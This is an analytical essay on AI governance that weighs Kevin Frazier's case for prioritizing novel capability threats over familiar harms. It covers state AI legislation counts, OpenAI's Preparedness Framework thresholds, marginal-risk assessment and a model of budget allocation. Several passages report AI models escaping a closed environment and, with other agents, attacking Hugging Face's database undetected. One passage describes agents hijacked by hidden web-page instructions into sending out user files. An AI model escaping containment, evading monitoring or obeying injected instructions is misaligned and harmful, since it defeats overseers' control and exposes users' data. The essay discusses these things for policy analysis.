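# Novel capability threats or familiar harms: where AI governance should put its attention

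## The proposal to put novel threats first, and the dispute around it

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face two kinds of danger. Familiar harms, such as fraud, biased hiring and fake sexual images of real people, existed before AI, but AI makes them cheaper, faster or more common. Novel capability threats arise when AI lets someone, or an AI system itself, do harm that was previously impossible or that very few people could do. The usual example is a person with no scientific training who builds a biological weapon with a model's help. Since about 2023, lawyers, researchers and politicians have argued over which kind of danger governments should deal with first.

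The dispute is over regulatory attention, meaning the limited legislative time, staff, money, expertise and enforcement effort that a government can spend on risks. In the United States, the states have been more active than Congress, but their legislative time is short. On average, fewer than 15 per cent of state bills become law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. In 21 states, bills that had not passed by the end of 2025 died and had to be reintroduced, according to the same firm's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues. Staff and money are short too. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) reports that the Trump administration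 proposed cutting the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, by more than 40 per cent.

Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at their time. A statute needs a more precise test than "most capable", so the frontier bills that the California and New York legislatures passed in 2025 used computing power. According to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, the bills covered developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and added conditions on cost.

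### Frazier's argument

Kevin Frazier, the AI innovation and law fellow at Texas Law, argued that AI governance should put novel threats first in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2025. Two events prompted him. First, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built an advanced model for less than the leading American laboratories spend and had released it for others to run. This suggested to Frazier that many more actors, including adversaries, could now reach the frontier. Second, Vice President JD Vance had signalled that the administration was done talking about "AI safety". Frazier took "AI security" to be its replacement and asked what it should include.

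Frazier proposes a "threshold breach" principle, which would put threats where AI creates a qualitatively new capability ahead of those where it merely intensifies an old problem. He classes deepfakes as an intensification because they are more convincing and easier to make than older fakes but sit on the same continuum. Help with designing pathogens is a breach, because it could let people without significant training do what only advanced state programmes could do before. He also counts as breaches software that finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities without human direction, and autonomous weapons that small forces can turn on larger powers. He would give such threats the "vast preponderance" of regulatory attention and resources, though he doesn't give a figure.

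Frazier acknowledges that privacy is hard to classify. AI can infer depression from a person's language or pregnancy from her purchases, and consent rules do not cover data that nobody collected from her. Frazier calls this a genuine breach, but he grants that reasonable people might see only an intensification, and he concludes that the principle is a guide and not a rigid classification. Later in the same essay, he lists privacy among the familiar problems that existing frameworks can handle with modest changes. His leading example therefore fits both categories, which does not refute the principle but suggests that its results depend heavily on how one applies it.

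He makes three proposals to Congress. The first would control specific capabilities through supervised access to systems that can predict protein folding or optimise genetic sequences, mandatory red-team tests (in which testers play the attacker) for autonomous systems, and hardware-level limits on computing for high-risk uses. The second is a national biodefence programme, with rapid identification of engineered organisms, a classified database of possible AI-designed threats and spare capacity to make vaccines. The third would harden critical infrastructure, for instance with backup control systems that have no network connection. Only the first regulates AI developers in the ordinary sense. The other two are mostly public spending on defence and would need money and specialists more than rules.

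Frazier calls everything else "boring AI", such as productivity tools, business analytics, educational tutors, and scheduling software for clinics. These products may cause harm, but he thinks consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, and to a lesser extent privacy law, deal with it well enough. He argues that new AI-specific duties would fall hardest on small firms, which cannot afford compliance departments, and so would protect incumbents.

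Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The worst novel harms are far larger than the worst familiar ones.
2. Governments must prevent novel harms in advance, because afterwards is too late.
3. Existing law, with modest adjustments, suffices for familiar harms.
4. Broad AI rules burden useful products.
5. A narrow security agenda can pass, because both parties care about national security and the agenda leaves most commerce alone.

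Frazier argues explicitly for the last three premises and mostly assumes the first two. He writes of weapons with greater fatality rates and of acting before malicious actors can exploit the new capabilities, but he doesn't estimate how large or how likely the harm would be. The five premises are also not enough to establish his conclusion. A government could accept them all and still give familiar harms plenty of attention if different people build vaccine capacity and prosecute fraud. To justify a "vast preponderance", one has to add that attention to one risk reduces the attention left for the other (crowding out), and that the next hour or dollar does more good when it goes to novel threats.

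Those who would put familiar harms first reject nearly every premise. They say the injuries are happening now and existing law is not stopping them, while the catastrophes remain forecasts. Prospect lists theft of intellectual property, displacement of jobs and the power of the AI companies among the risks already evident, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that regulation built around a "future fantasy" means "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Some critics add that talk of catastrophe suits the industry. Others dispute the first premise directly. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of five panellists in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), fears a slow-moving catastrophe in which incremental harms such as distrust, inequality and weakened institutions worsen over time, as climate change does. If he is right, familiar harms could add up to something as large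 as the sudden disasters, with no threshold for a regulator to watch.

### From the 2023 statement to the alarm of 2026

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and technology leaders, signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a survey from that year in which experts gave a median chance of 5 per cent that artificial superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century.

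At this stage people argued mainly about whether to prioritize present or future harms. At the RAND event, published in March 2024, Boudreaux described a slow decline, while the possible resurrection of smallpox kept his colleague Jeff Alstott up at night. A month later Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, objected to this framing. They pointed out that red-teaming a model can catch toxic outputs today and also show how much dangerous information the model holds. They feared that the dispute would leave both camps with no regulation at all.

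Frazier sorts dangers by the kind of capability involved instead of by date, so a novel threat may already be here. Something of the sort happened in July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment during an exercise and, together with a large collective of other AI agents, attacked the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face noticed. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public post saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 153 million views within 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

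Politicians could not easily ignore this. That weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and independent evaluators inside AI companies. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support, but President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China. By mid-October, AI executives had met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary set of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

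The sceptics had also changed their reply, arguing less that the danger was far off and more that it was not new. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial of 12 October, blames the "rogue" incidents mainly on oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate, and describes the AI-enabled hacking episodes as faster or more sophisticated uses of traditional methods. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more generally that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. This reply is awkward for Frazier because autonomous cyberattack is one of his central examples of a breach. If the sceptics describe the incidents correctly, his own principle would move them closer to the familiar harms. Neither piece concludes that governments should do nothing, and the editorial calls on Congress to require confidential disclosure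 of dangerous capabilities and to fund tests of high-risk models.

### What legislators have worked on

Frazier also makes the factual claim that legislators around the world "overwhelmingly" work on content, bias and misinformation while novel threats go largely unaddressed. Counts of American state bills allow a partial check. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024 (MultiState, *2025 State of State AI Policy*; 2025 figures rounded in Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

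Of the 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes. Another 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27, such as those that set up study groups, contain no mandate. Only two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are safety laws for frontier models. They require developers to write and share safety reports. Most of the deepfake laws concern sexual images. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 deepfake laws by 10 July, 42 on sexually explicit material and only 8 on political communications.

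Failed bills also took attention to draft and, usually, to hear. In *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental*, Gluck and colleagues sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private industry. Frontier and foundation models account for 2.9 per cent of their categories and "AI safety" for 5.4 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for automated decisions and other high-risk uses, 9.6 per cent for employment and 8.8 per cent for health. The combined 8.3 per cent for the first two overstates attention to novel threats, because the survey's definition of "AI safety" includes testing and whistleblower rules for AI harms of any kind. The survey also leaves out changes to criminal statutes, where many of the deepfake bills belong.

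| Count | What it covers | Total | Aimed at frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | Industry-facing state bills introduced in 2025 | 210 | 2.9 per cent, plus 5.4 per cent on "AI safety" |
| MultiState | State AI laws enacted in 2025 | 144 | 2 laws |
| Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* | State AI laws enacted from January to 1 July 2026 | 109 | One narrow provision (Connecticut); one bill through the legislature (Illinois) |

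The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found only 260 measures up to late June 2025, and Brennen and colleagues counted 159 laws for the full year, while MultiState counted 144. Even so, Frazier is right on the narrow point that American states legislated mostly on familiar harms.

It is less clear how much this helps Frazier's argument. Counting laws is a poor way to measure attention. A committee may need only an afternoon for a clause that extends an existing offence to synthetic images, whereas California's frontier law came after an earlier bill, a governor's veto and an expert report. Curl and Rozenshtein think that law and New York's are becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic risk. Many of the deepfake laws also look like the modest adjustment of existing law that Frazier recommends. He fears broad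 rules, but Brennen and colleagues record that legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and that every one failed. States can also be expected to leave bioweapons and military systems to the federal government. Frazier addresses his proposals to Congress, and state bills do not show how Congress spends its time.

The balance had not shifted by the middle of 2026. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, drew the most legislation, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Most of these require a warning that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content for minors. At least six laws restrict health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Illinois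 legislators passed a bill requiring yearly third-party audits, and Connecticut enacted only whistleblower protection for developers' employees.

The choice of familiar harm did change. Broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, including Colorado's pioneering 2024 law, nearly collapsed, and child safety took their place. Brennen suspects federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order was part of a wider push for preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state law, but it named child safety among the subjects that Washington should leave to the states. The administration also opposed state frontier laws, yet it had restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds, and a count of bills misses this attention to novel threats. Brennen's count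 also stops on 1 July, before the attack on Hugging Face and two months before Coxon's post, so it cannot show whether the alarm influenced any legislature.

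## What makes a threat novel

Under Frazier's principle, a government should prioritize a threat when AI has created something qualitatively new. To apply the principle, the government needs to know what "new" means, but people in this debate use the word in at least four ways.

In the narrowest sense, a threat is novel if it causes a kind of harm that nothing could cause before. Clear cases are hard to find. One candidate is the hijacking of AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent treats them as commands and sends the user's files to a stranger. A sceptic can still call this ordinary theft.

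More often, people call a threat novel because many more people can now cause an old harm. Several states built biological weapons in the twentieth century. If a model could guide an untrained person through the same work, the kind of harm would not be new, but more people could cause it, perhaps vastly more.

By "novel", others mean that a threat carries a large marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The size of this risk depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. A model may add a great deal of risk compared with a library and a search engine, but almost none compared with a rival model released a month earlier.

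Lawyers tend to call a threat novel when it involves a legal gap, meaning a harm that existing law cannot adequately prevent, punish or compensate, even with modest changes. The technology need not be new, since a decades-old practice can escape the law if no legislature has addressed it. An old fraud statute may also already cover a new technique.

A threat can be new in one of these senses and old in the rest, and the remedy depends on which. A legal gap calls for legislation. Wider access calls for some control over whoever supplies the missing skill or material. Another law against the final act may do little in that case, because acts such as murder are already illegal.

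### How Frazier's test shifts

Frazier's essay in The Regulatory Review contains all four meanings. He starts with capability leaps that create new "threat vectors" (methods of attack), which suggests a new kind of harm. He then asks for a marked jump beyond existing dangers, which is a matter of marginal risk. For weapons, he looks for capabilities that were "previously impossible or limited to a small set of highly resourced actors", and the second half of that phrase is about access. Finally, he recommends his framework because it directs attention to where existing rules are most clearly inadequate, which is the legal gap.

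His cases count as novel for different reasons. Pathogen design qualifies mostly because AI could give more people access to it, although he adds that AI might also produce deadlier or more transmissible variants, which would come closer to a new kind of harm. He says the main concern with autonomous weapons is who can deploy them and how far they operate without human control. His example is the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, who have already sent swarms of drones against ships. He concedes that cyberattacks are decades old but argues that AI can make them faster, larger in scale and independent of human direction, so that case depends on marginal risk. The inference of private facts qualifies because consent rules do not cover it.

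Frazier rejects deepfakes as a breach because they lie on the same continuum as older fakes, but applies a less strict test to the weapons cases. Pathogens, drones and hacking also lie on a continuum with what came before, yet Frazier counts them as breaches because of who can now use them or how much more they can do.

A legislator who has to divide a budget by the principle needs to know which of the four tests takes priority when they give different results. One could defend the principle by saying that "novel" is a cluster concept, covering any threat that meets enough of the tests, but that would not settle which test takes priority.

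### New, severe, future and speculative

People also confuse novelty with three other properties. The first is severity, the size of the harm. Nuclear war would be as severe as anything in this debate, but it has been possible for three generations. An attack that hijacks a shopping agent and makes it order the wrong shoes is quite new but does little harm.

Whether a threat is novel is separate from whether it lies in the future. If the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was novel, then a novel event has already happened, whereas a faked video on the eve of the next election would be a familiar harm still to come. "Speculative" describes the evidence, and a threat is speculative when nobody can show in reasonable detail how it would come about. Predictions about familiar harms can be speculative too, such as the prediction that deepfakes will decide a national election.

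The confusion persists partly because the favourite example has all these properties. A pandemic started by an untrained person with a chatbot would be severe and new in at least one sense, it has not happened, and critics call it speculative. That example alone cannot show which property makes the threat a priority. Much of its force seems to come from the number of deaths, and an equally deadly threat with a long history would have the same claim to attention.

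### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has a definition that keeps most of these properties apart. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company chooses which abilities of its models to test and guard most closely. It calls them Tracked Categories, and the version of April 2025 has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability goes on the list if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

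- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could amount to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described, including at that scale, by that actor or at that cost. The framework gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
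- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

Novelty is only one condition here, and a fairly easy one to meet. "Net new" covers scale, actor and cost, so a type of fraud could qualify if committing it costs a hundredth of what it did in 2021, even though the crime itself is old. The severity threshold excludes much more. A wave of fraud that caused $50 billion in losses would fall below it, as would a failure that killed several hundred people. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many lesser harms by other means.

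The same bar helps explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. OpenAI said that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to show how its practices match Californian and European rules, does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges there that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Even within one company, then, a list of priority threats depends on its purpose.

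Measurability would be a poor criterion for a government to copy. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material. The choice is practical for a company, which cannot set a threshold it is unable to test. But a danger is no smaller when outsiders cannot measure it, and a government has the classified access that OpenAI lacks.

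Within each tracked category, OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical if there is a real chance that it opens a new kind of route to such harm, one with "no ready precedent".

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis without human intervention |
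| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

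OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could introduce unprecedented ones. Frazier relies on the same difference between degree and kind, but his leading example, help for an amateur with a known pathogen, is a High capability because it increases an existing danger. (Frazier's amateur is even less prepared than OpenAI's, who has some relevant training.) Only the new, deadlier pathogens he also mentions would be Critical.

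OpenAI commits to adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and under the framework it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. OpenAI is therefore strictest about new kinds of danger, but it also takes responsibility for large increases in existing ones. Frazier offers nothing like the High level for harms that he classes as intensifications.

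These definitions may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. One reason was the breach. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold is of little use if the developer does not notice that a model has come near it. The other reason was a model called Astra, which seemed likely to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

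OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, is more guarded. It says that OpenAI needs a broader approach, which "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and still linked to the framework announcement of April 2025. That version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, mentions that OpenAI is preparing a framework for safety cases (structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks), but it is unclear whether this is the promised rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is a general account of containment, monitoring and incident response. No replacement for the 2025 version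 has come to light, so its five criteria and two levels are the latest known.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Applying a criterion such as "net new" requires working out what AI adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for this. It assesses how much danger open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. To illustrate the steps, suppose a company releases a free tool for cloning voices.

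The analyst first specifies who attacks whom, and how. In this example, a fraudster phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice and asks for bail money. Criminals have long posed as relatives, so the second step is to assess the existing risk, meaning how much of this fraud would happen without the tool. The third is to list the existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual transfers. The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after these steps. Marginal risk is the extra fraud that the tool would cause, given the existing crime and defences. The fifth step is to ask how easily the defences could adapt to that extra fraud. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions so that a critic can see which to dispute.

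Checking what people could already do without a model is useful because it is easy to show that the model will answer a dangerous question and much harder to show that the answer was out of reach before. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. This finding was about the studies and did not establish that the risk was small, although opponents of regulation sometimes read it that way.

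The test's weakness is its baseline. If the analyst compares each new model with whatever is already available, each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Every release in a long series can then add a little danger and still pass the test. By the end, the danger may be many times what it was at the start, without the full increase appearing in any single assessment.

OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its biological threshold is fixed to the tools of 2021, but the safeguards it requires can change. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the release, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the adjustment publicly and remains more protective than the rival. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust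 its safeguards but not drop them, which is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. However, OpenAI would judge the change in overall risk against a baseline that already includes the rival's system. Several developers could therefore loosen their safeguards in turn, and each could honestly report that its own step made no meaningful difference.

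The moving baseline is the right one for a government deciding whether to block a single release, because blocking a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is free to download. To decide how much attention a danger deserves, the government needs to know how far the danger has grown in total, which requires a fixed date. But as the years pass, more and more everyday activity will count as new compared with 2021, and the comparison doesn't show which company or product is responsible.

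### A fraud that becomes cheaper

A thought experiment shows what the moving baseline can miss. Suppose a fraudster needs $1,000 to prepare one convincing call in a cloned voice, mostly to pay for skilled time spent finding recordings, building the clone and learning enough about the family. One call in a hundred succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, *L* the sum stolen and *c* the cost of the call, the call is worth making only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a successful call must bring in more than a hundred times what each call costs. Now suppose the cost falls tenfold, four times in a row. The figures are made up, but the reasoning does not depend much on their exact values.

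| Cost of one call | Smallest theft that pays | Calls for $10,000 | Victims to be expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $100 | $10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| $10 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| $1 | $100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| $0.10 | $10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

At $1,000 a call, the fraudster can profitably target only wealthy families. At ten cents, the fraudster can profitably call anyone who has a telephone and ten dollars. A regulator who compares each row with the one above it will find the same crime, the same technique and a somewhat wider circle of victims. No row marks the point at which impersonation first becomes possible. The cost could also fall from $1,000 to ten cents over about 41 releases, each a fifth cheaper to use than the one before. Even if somebody would notice the tenfold drop between rows as a leap, none of these smaller drops would look like one.

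The situation around the crime changes in kind. Detectives can investigate a handful of $100,000 thefts, and a bank can call back the few customers who move large sums, but detectives cannot investigate a thousand small thefts by every fraudster in the country. By the bottom row of the table, nobody can trust a relative's voice on the phone, as people could when the crime was expensive.

The example leaves out that people would grow suspicious and that defenders would get cheaper tools too. If only one call in ten thousand succeeded, a thief paying ten cents a call would have to steal $1,000 from each victim to break even, and the crime would be back in the third row. Whether falling costs lead to mass fraud therefore depends on how quickly banks, telephone companies and the public adapt, and a government that ignores the crime because it is familiar is less likely to help them adapt in time.

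Whether a change is of degree or of kind depends on how one describes it. "Someone lies about who he is on the telephone" describes every row equally well, while "everyone is now worth defrauding" is true only of the last. The same applies to Frazier's favourite case, the deliberate release of a pathogen. The danger is old, and the number of people capable of it may rise gradually, from a few state programmes to trained biologists to amateurs. Frazier sees a breach because he counts the people, but he would see an intensification if he looked only at the act. His critics do the reverse with fraud and fake images.

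### Deepfakes and inferred facts

A fake image can humiliate its victim, damage her reputation or deceive others about her, and people understood these harms long before AI. Frazier is therefore right to call deepfakes familiar on the narrowest meaning of novelty, but not if wider access counts as novel. A convincing fake used to take skill and hours of work, but now a schoolboy can make a sexual image of a classmate from one photograph. If AI makes bioweapons novel by giving an untrained person an expert's abilities, it makes these images novel for the same reason. The difference between the two cases is how many people could die, which is a matter of severity.

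Marginal risk doesn't support Frazier's principle either. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, and saw several ways to defend against it. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, and thought that defences would be difficult. One of Frazier's familiar harms therefore ranked above one of his breaches. The assessment of software flaws predates models such as Astra, and the ranking might well be different now. But we would have to measure the risks to find out, whereas Frazier's principle was supposed to determine the ranking from the nature of the threat.

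Inference is harder to classify as new or familiar. Frazier describes two forms besides guesses about depression or pregnancy. In the first, someone combines purchase records, travel data and social media posts to learn a fact that another person had deliberately withheld from each company. In the second, a system predicts an illness or a troubled relationship before the person knows of it, so she cannot consent to sharing it. The second form is the strongest candidate for a new kind of harm, although doctors and insurers have long made similar predictions.

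Some of this is not new, even against the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's test. Charles Duhigg reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the retailer Target was using ordinary statistics to estimate from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. The outcome was therefore available well before 2021, at least to a large company with analysts and data. As with deepfakes, the change is mainly in access. A jealous former partner could not have made such inferences then, but can now give a chatbot several years of someone's posts and ask what they reveal.

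The legal gap is the stronger reason to treat inference as a novel threat, and it may also explain why Frazier puts privacy in both of his categories. Collecting data without permission is a familiar harm, and modest amendments to existing law may well be enough to address it. They may not be enough for inference from data that a company holds lawfully. Frazier could resolve the contradiction by dividing privacy in two, but he would then have to admit that inference counts as novel because of a gap in the law rather than a leap in capability.

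It is therefore best to ask separately whether a capability is new and whether existing law covers it. In the table that follows, a capability is new if a person or an AI system can now do something that they could not do with the tools of 2021. Under Frazier's principle, attention should go to the upper row. A legislature deciding where to write new law would do better to start with the left-hand column, because a new capability that existing law already covers mostly needs investigators, testing and money for defence. The examples are simplified, and lawyers could dispute where some of them belong.

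| | Existing law leaves a gap | Existing law is enough, perhaps with modest changes |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A model guides an untrained person towards a known pathogen. Weapons laws punish the attacker, too late for the victims. | Someone who cannot write code uses a model to break into a company's network. Unauthorised access is already a crime. |
| No new capability | A shop infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant. Consent rules cover what it collects, and it never collected this. | A trader posts a dozen fake reviews written by a chatbot. He could have written them himself, and consumer law forbids them either way. |

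## How much the size and permanence of rare disasters should count

Two of Frazier's premises concern the size of novel harms and the need to prevent them in advance. Size alone cannot decide where attention should go, because a disaster that kills a million people but strikes once in 100,000 years kills an average of ten people a year, fewer than many ordinary hazards. Analysts compare risks by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. They also need to know each risk's tractability, meaning how much of the loss a given amount of effort would prevent.

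### Dividing a budget between two risks

A model with invented numbers shows how expected loss and tractability work together. Suppose a government has 100 units of attention to divide between two risks. A familiar harm kills 1,000 people every year. A novel threat has a chance *p* of striking in any given year and would kill a million people at once. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, each risk has an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year.

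Spending *x* units on a risk with an expected yearly loss of *L* averts

*L*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how readily the risk responds to effort. The formula builds in diminishing returns, on the assumption that officials take the most effective measures first. With *k* at 0.05, the first unit spent on the familiar harm saves about 49 lives a year and the fifty-first saves four.

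In the best division, one more unit would save the same number of lives whichever risk received it. Otherwise the government could save more people by moving a unit across. An extra unit saves lives at the rate *kL*e^(−*kx*), so one sets the two rates equal, makes the two shares add up to 100 and takes logarithms. If *k* is 0.05 for both risks, the novel threat should get

50 + 10 ln(*L*_novel / *L*_familiar)

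units, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, the share moves slowly. Each tenfold rise in the novel threat's expected loss adds only 23 units to its share, which goes from 27 units at a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent to 50 at 0.1 per cent and 73 at 1 per cent. If Frazier's "vast preponderance" means 90 units, *p* would have to be about 5.5 per cent, or one such disaster every 18 years on average.

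Some risk managers would reach 90 units much sooner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, that rule would give the novel threat 91 units instead of 73. In the model, this leads to about 220 more deaths a year, because the last units spent on the novel threat do very little and would prevent more deaths if spent on the familiar harm.

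The calculations so far treat both risks as equally easy to reduce. Now suppose the novel threat is harder to reduce, with *k* at 0.01, and *p* is 0.1 per cent. Out of 100 units, the novel threat should now get about 57, which is more than before even though each unit does less good there. This is because the other 43 units prevent almost nine tenths of the familiar harm, so spending more on it would achieve little. Out of a budget of only 20 units, the novel threat should get nothing, because the first unit spent on it would save ten lives a year, while even the twentieth unit spent on the familiar harm would save nineteen.

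| Yearly chance of the novel disaster | Expected deaths a year | Share of 100 units, both risks equally tractable | Share of 100 units, novel threat harder to reduce | Share of 20 units, novel threat harder to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 73 | 95 | 20 |
| 5.5% | 55,000 | 90 | 100 | 20 |

A larger expected loss therefore justifies more attention, but if both risks respond equally well to spending, putting nearly all attention on one is justified only when its expected loss is about 55 times the other's. But a novel threat that is harder to reduce can deserve 90 units at a yearly chance of only 0.75 per cent, because spending on it keeps doing some good long after the familiar harm has run out of cheap remedies. With a small budget, the best allocation can also shift entirely from one risk to the other, which is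 a reason for a tiny agency to specialise.

Frazier's advice might therefore not suit money and legislative time equally well. Vaccine capacity can probably absorb a lot of money before the returns fall off, but a legislature that has already spent a month on a statute for frontier developers may gain little from a second.

### What the probability estimates measure

The model takes *p* as an input, but experts disagree widely about its value. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. In its slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human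 workers, while in its rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean of 21% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | Median of 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
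| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2100 | Median of 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median of 62% |

The figures of 21 per cent and 0.08 per cent are compatible because they describe different events. Killing a tenth of humanity would take more than 800 million deaths, whereas a loss of $100 billion is far more easily reached. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore have counted ordinary online fraud as a catastrophe. It is unclear how many did, but the model should not use 21 per cent as the chance of a million deaths.

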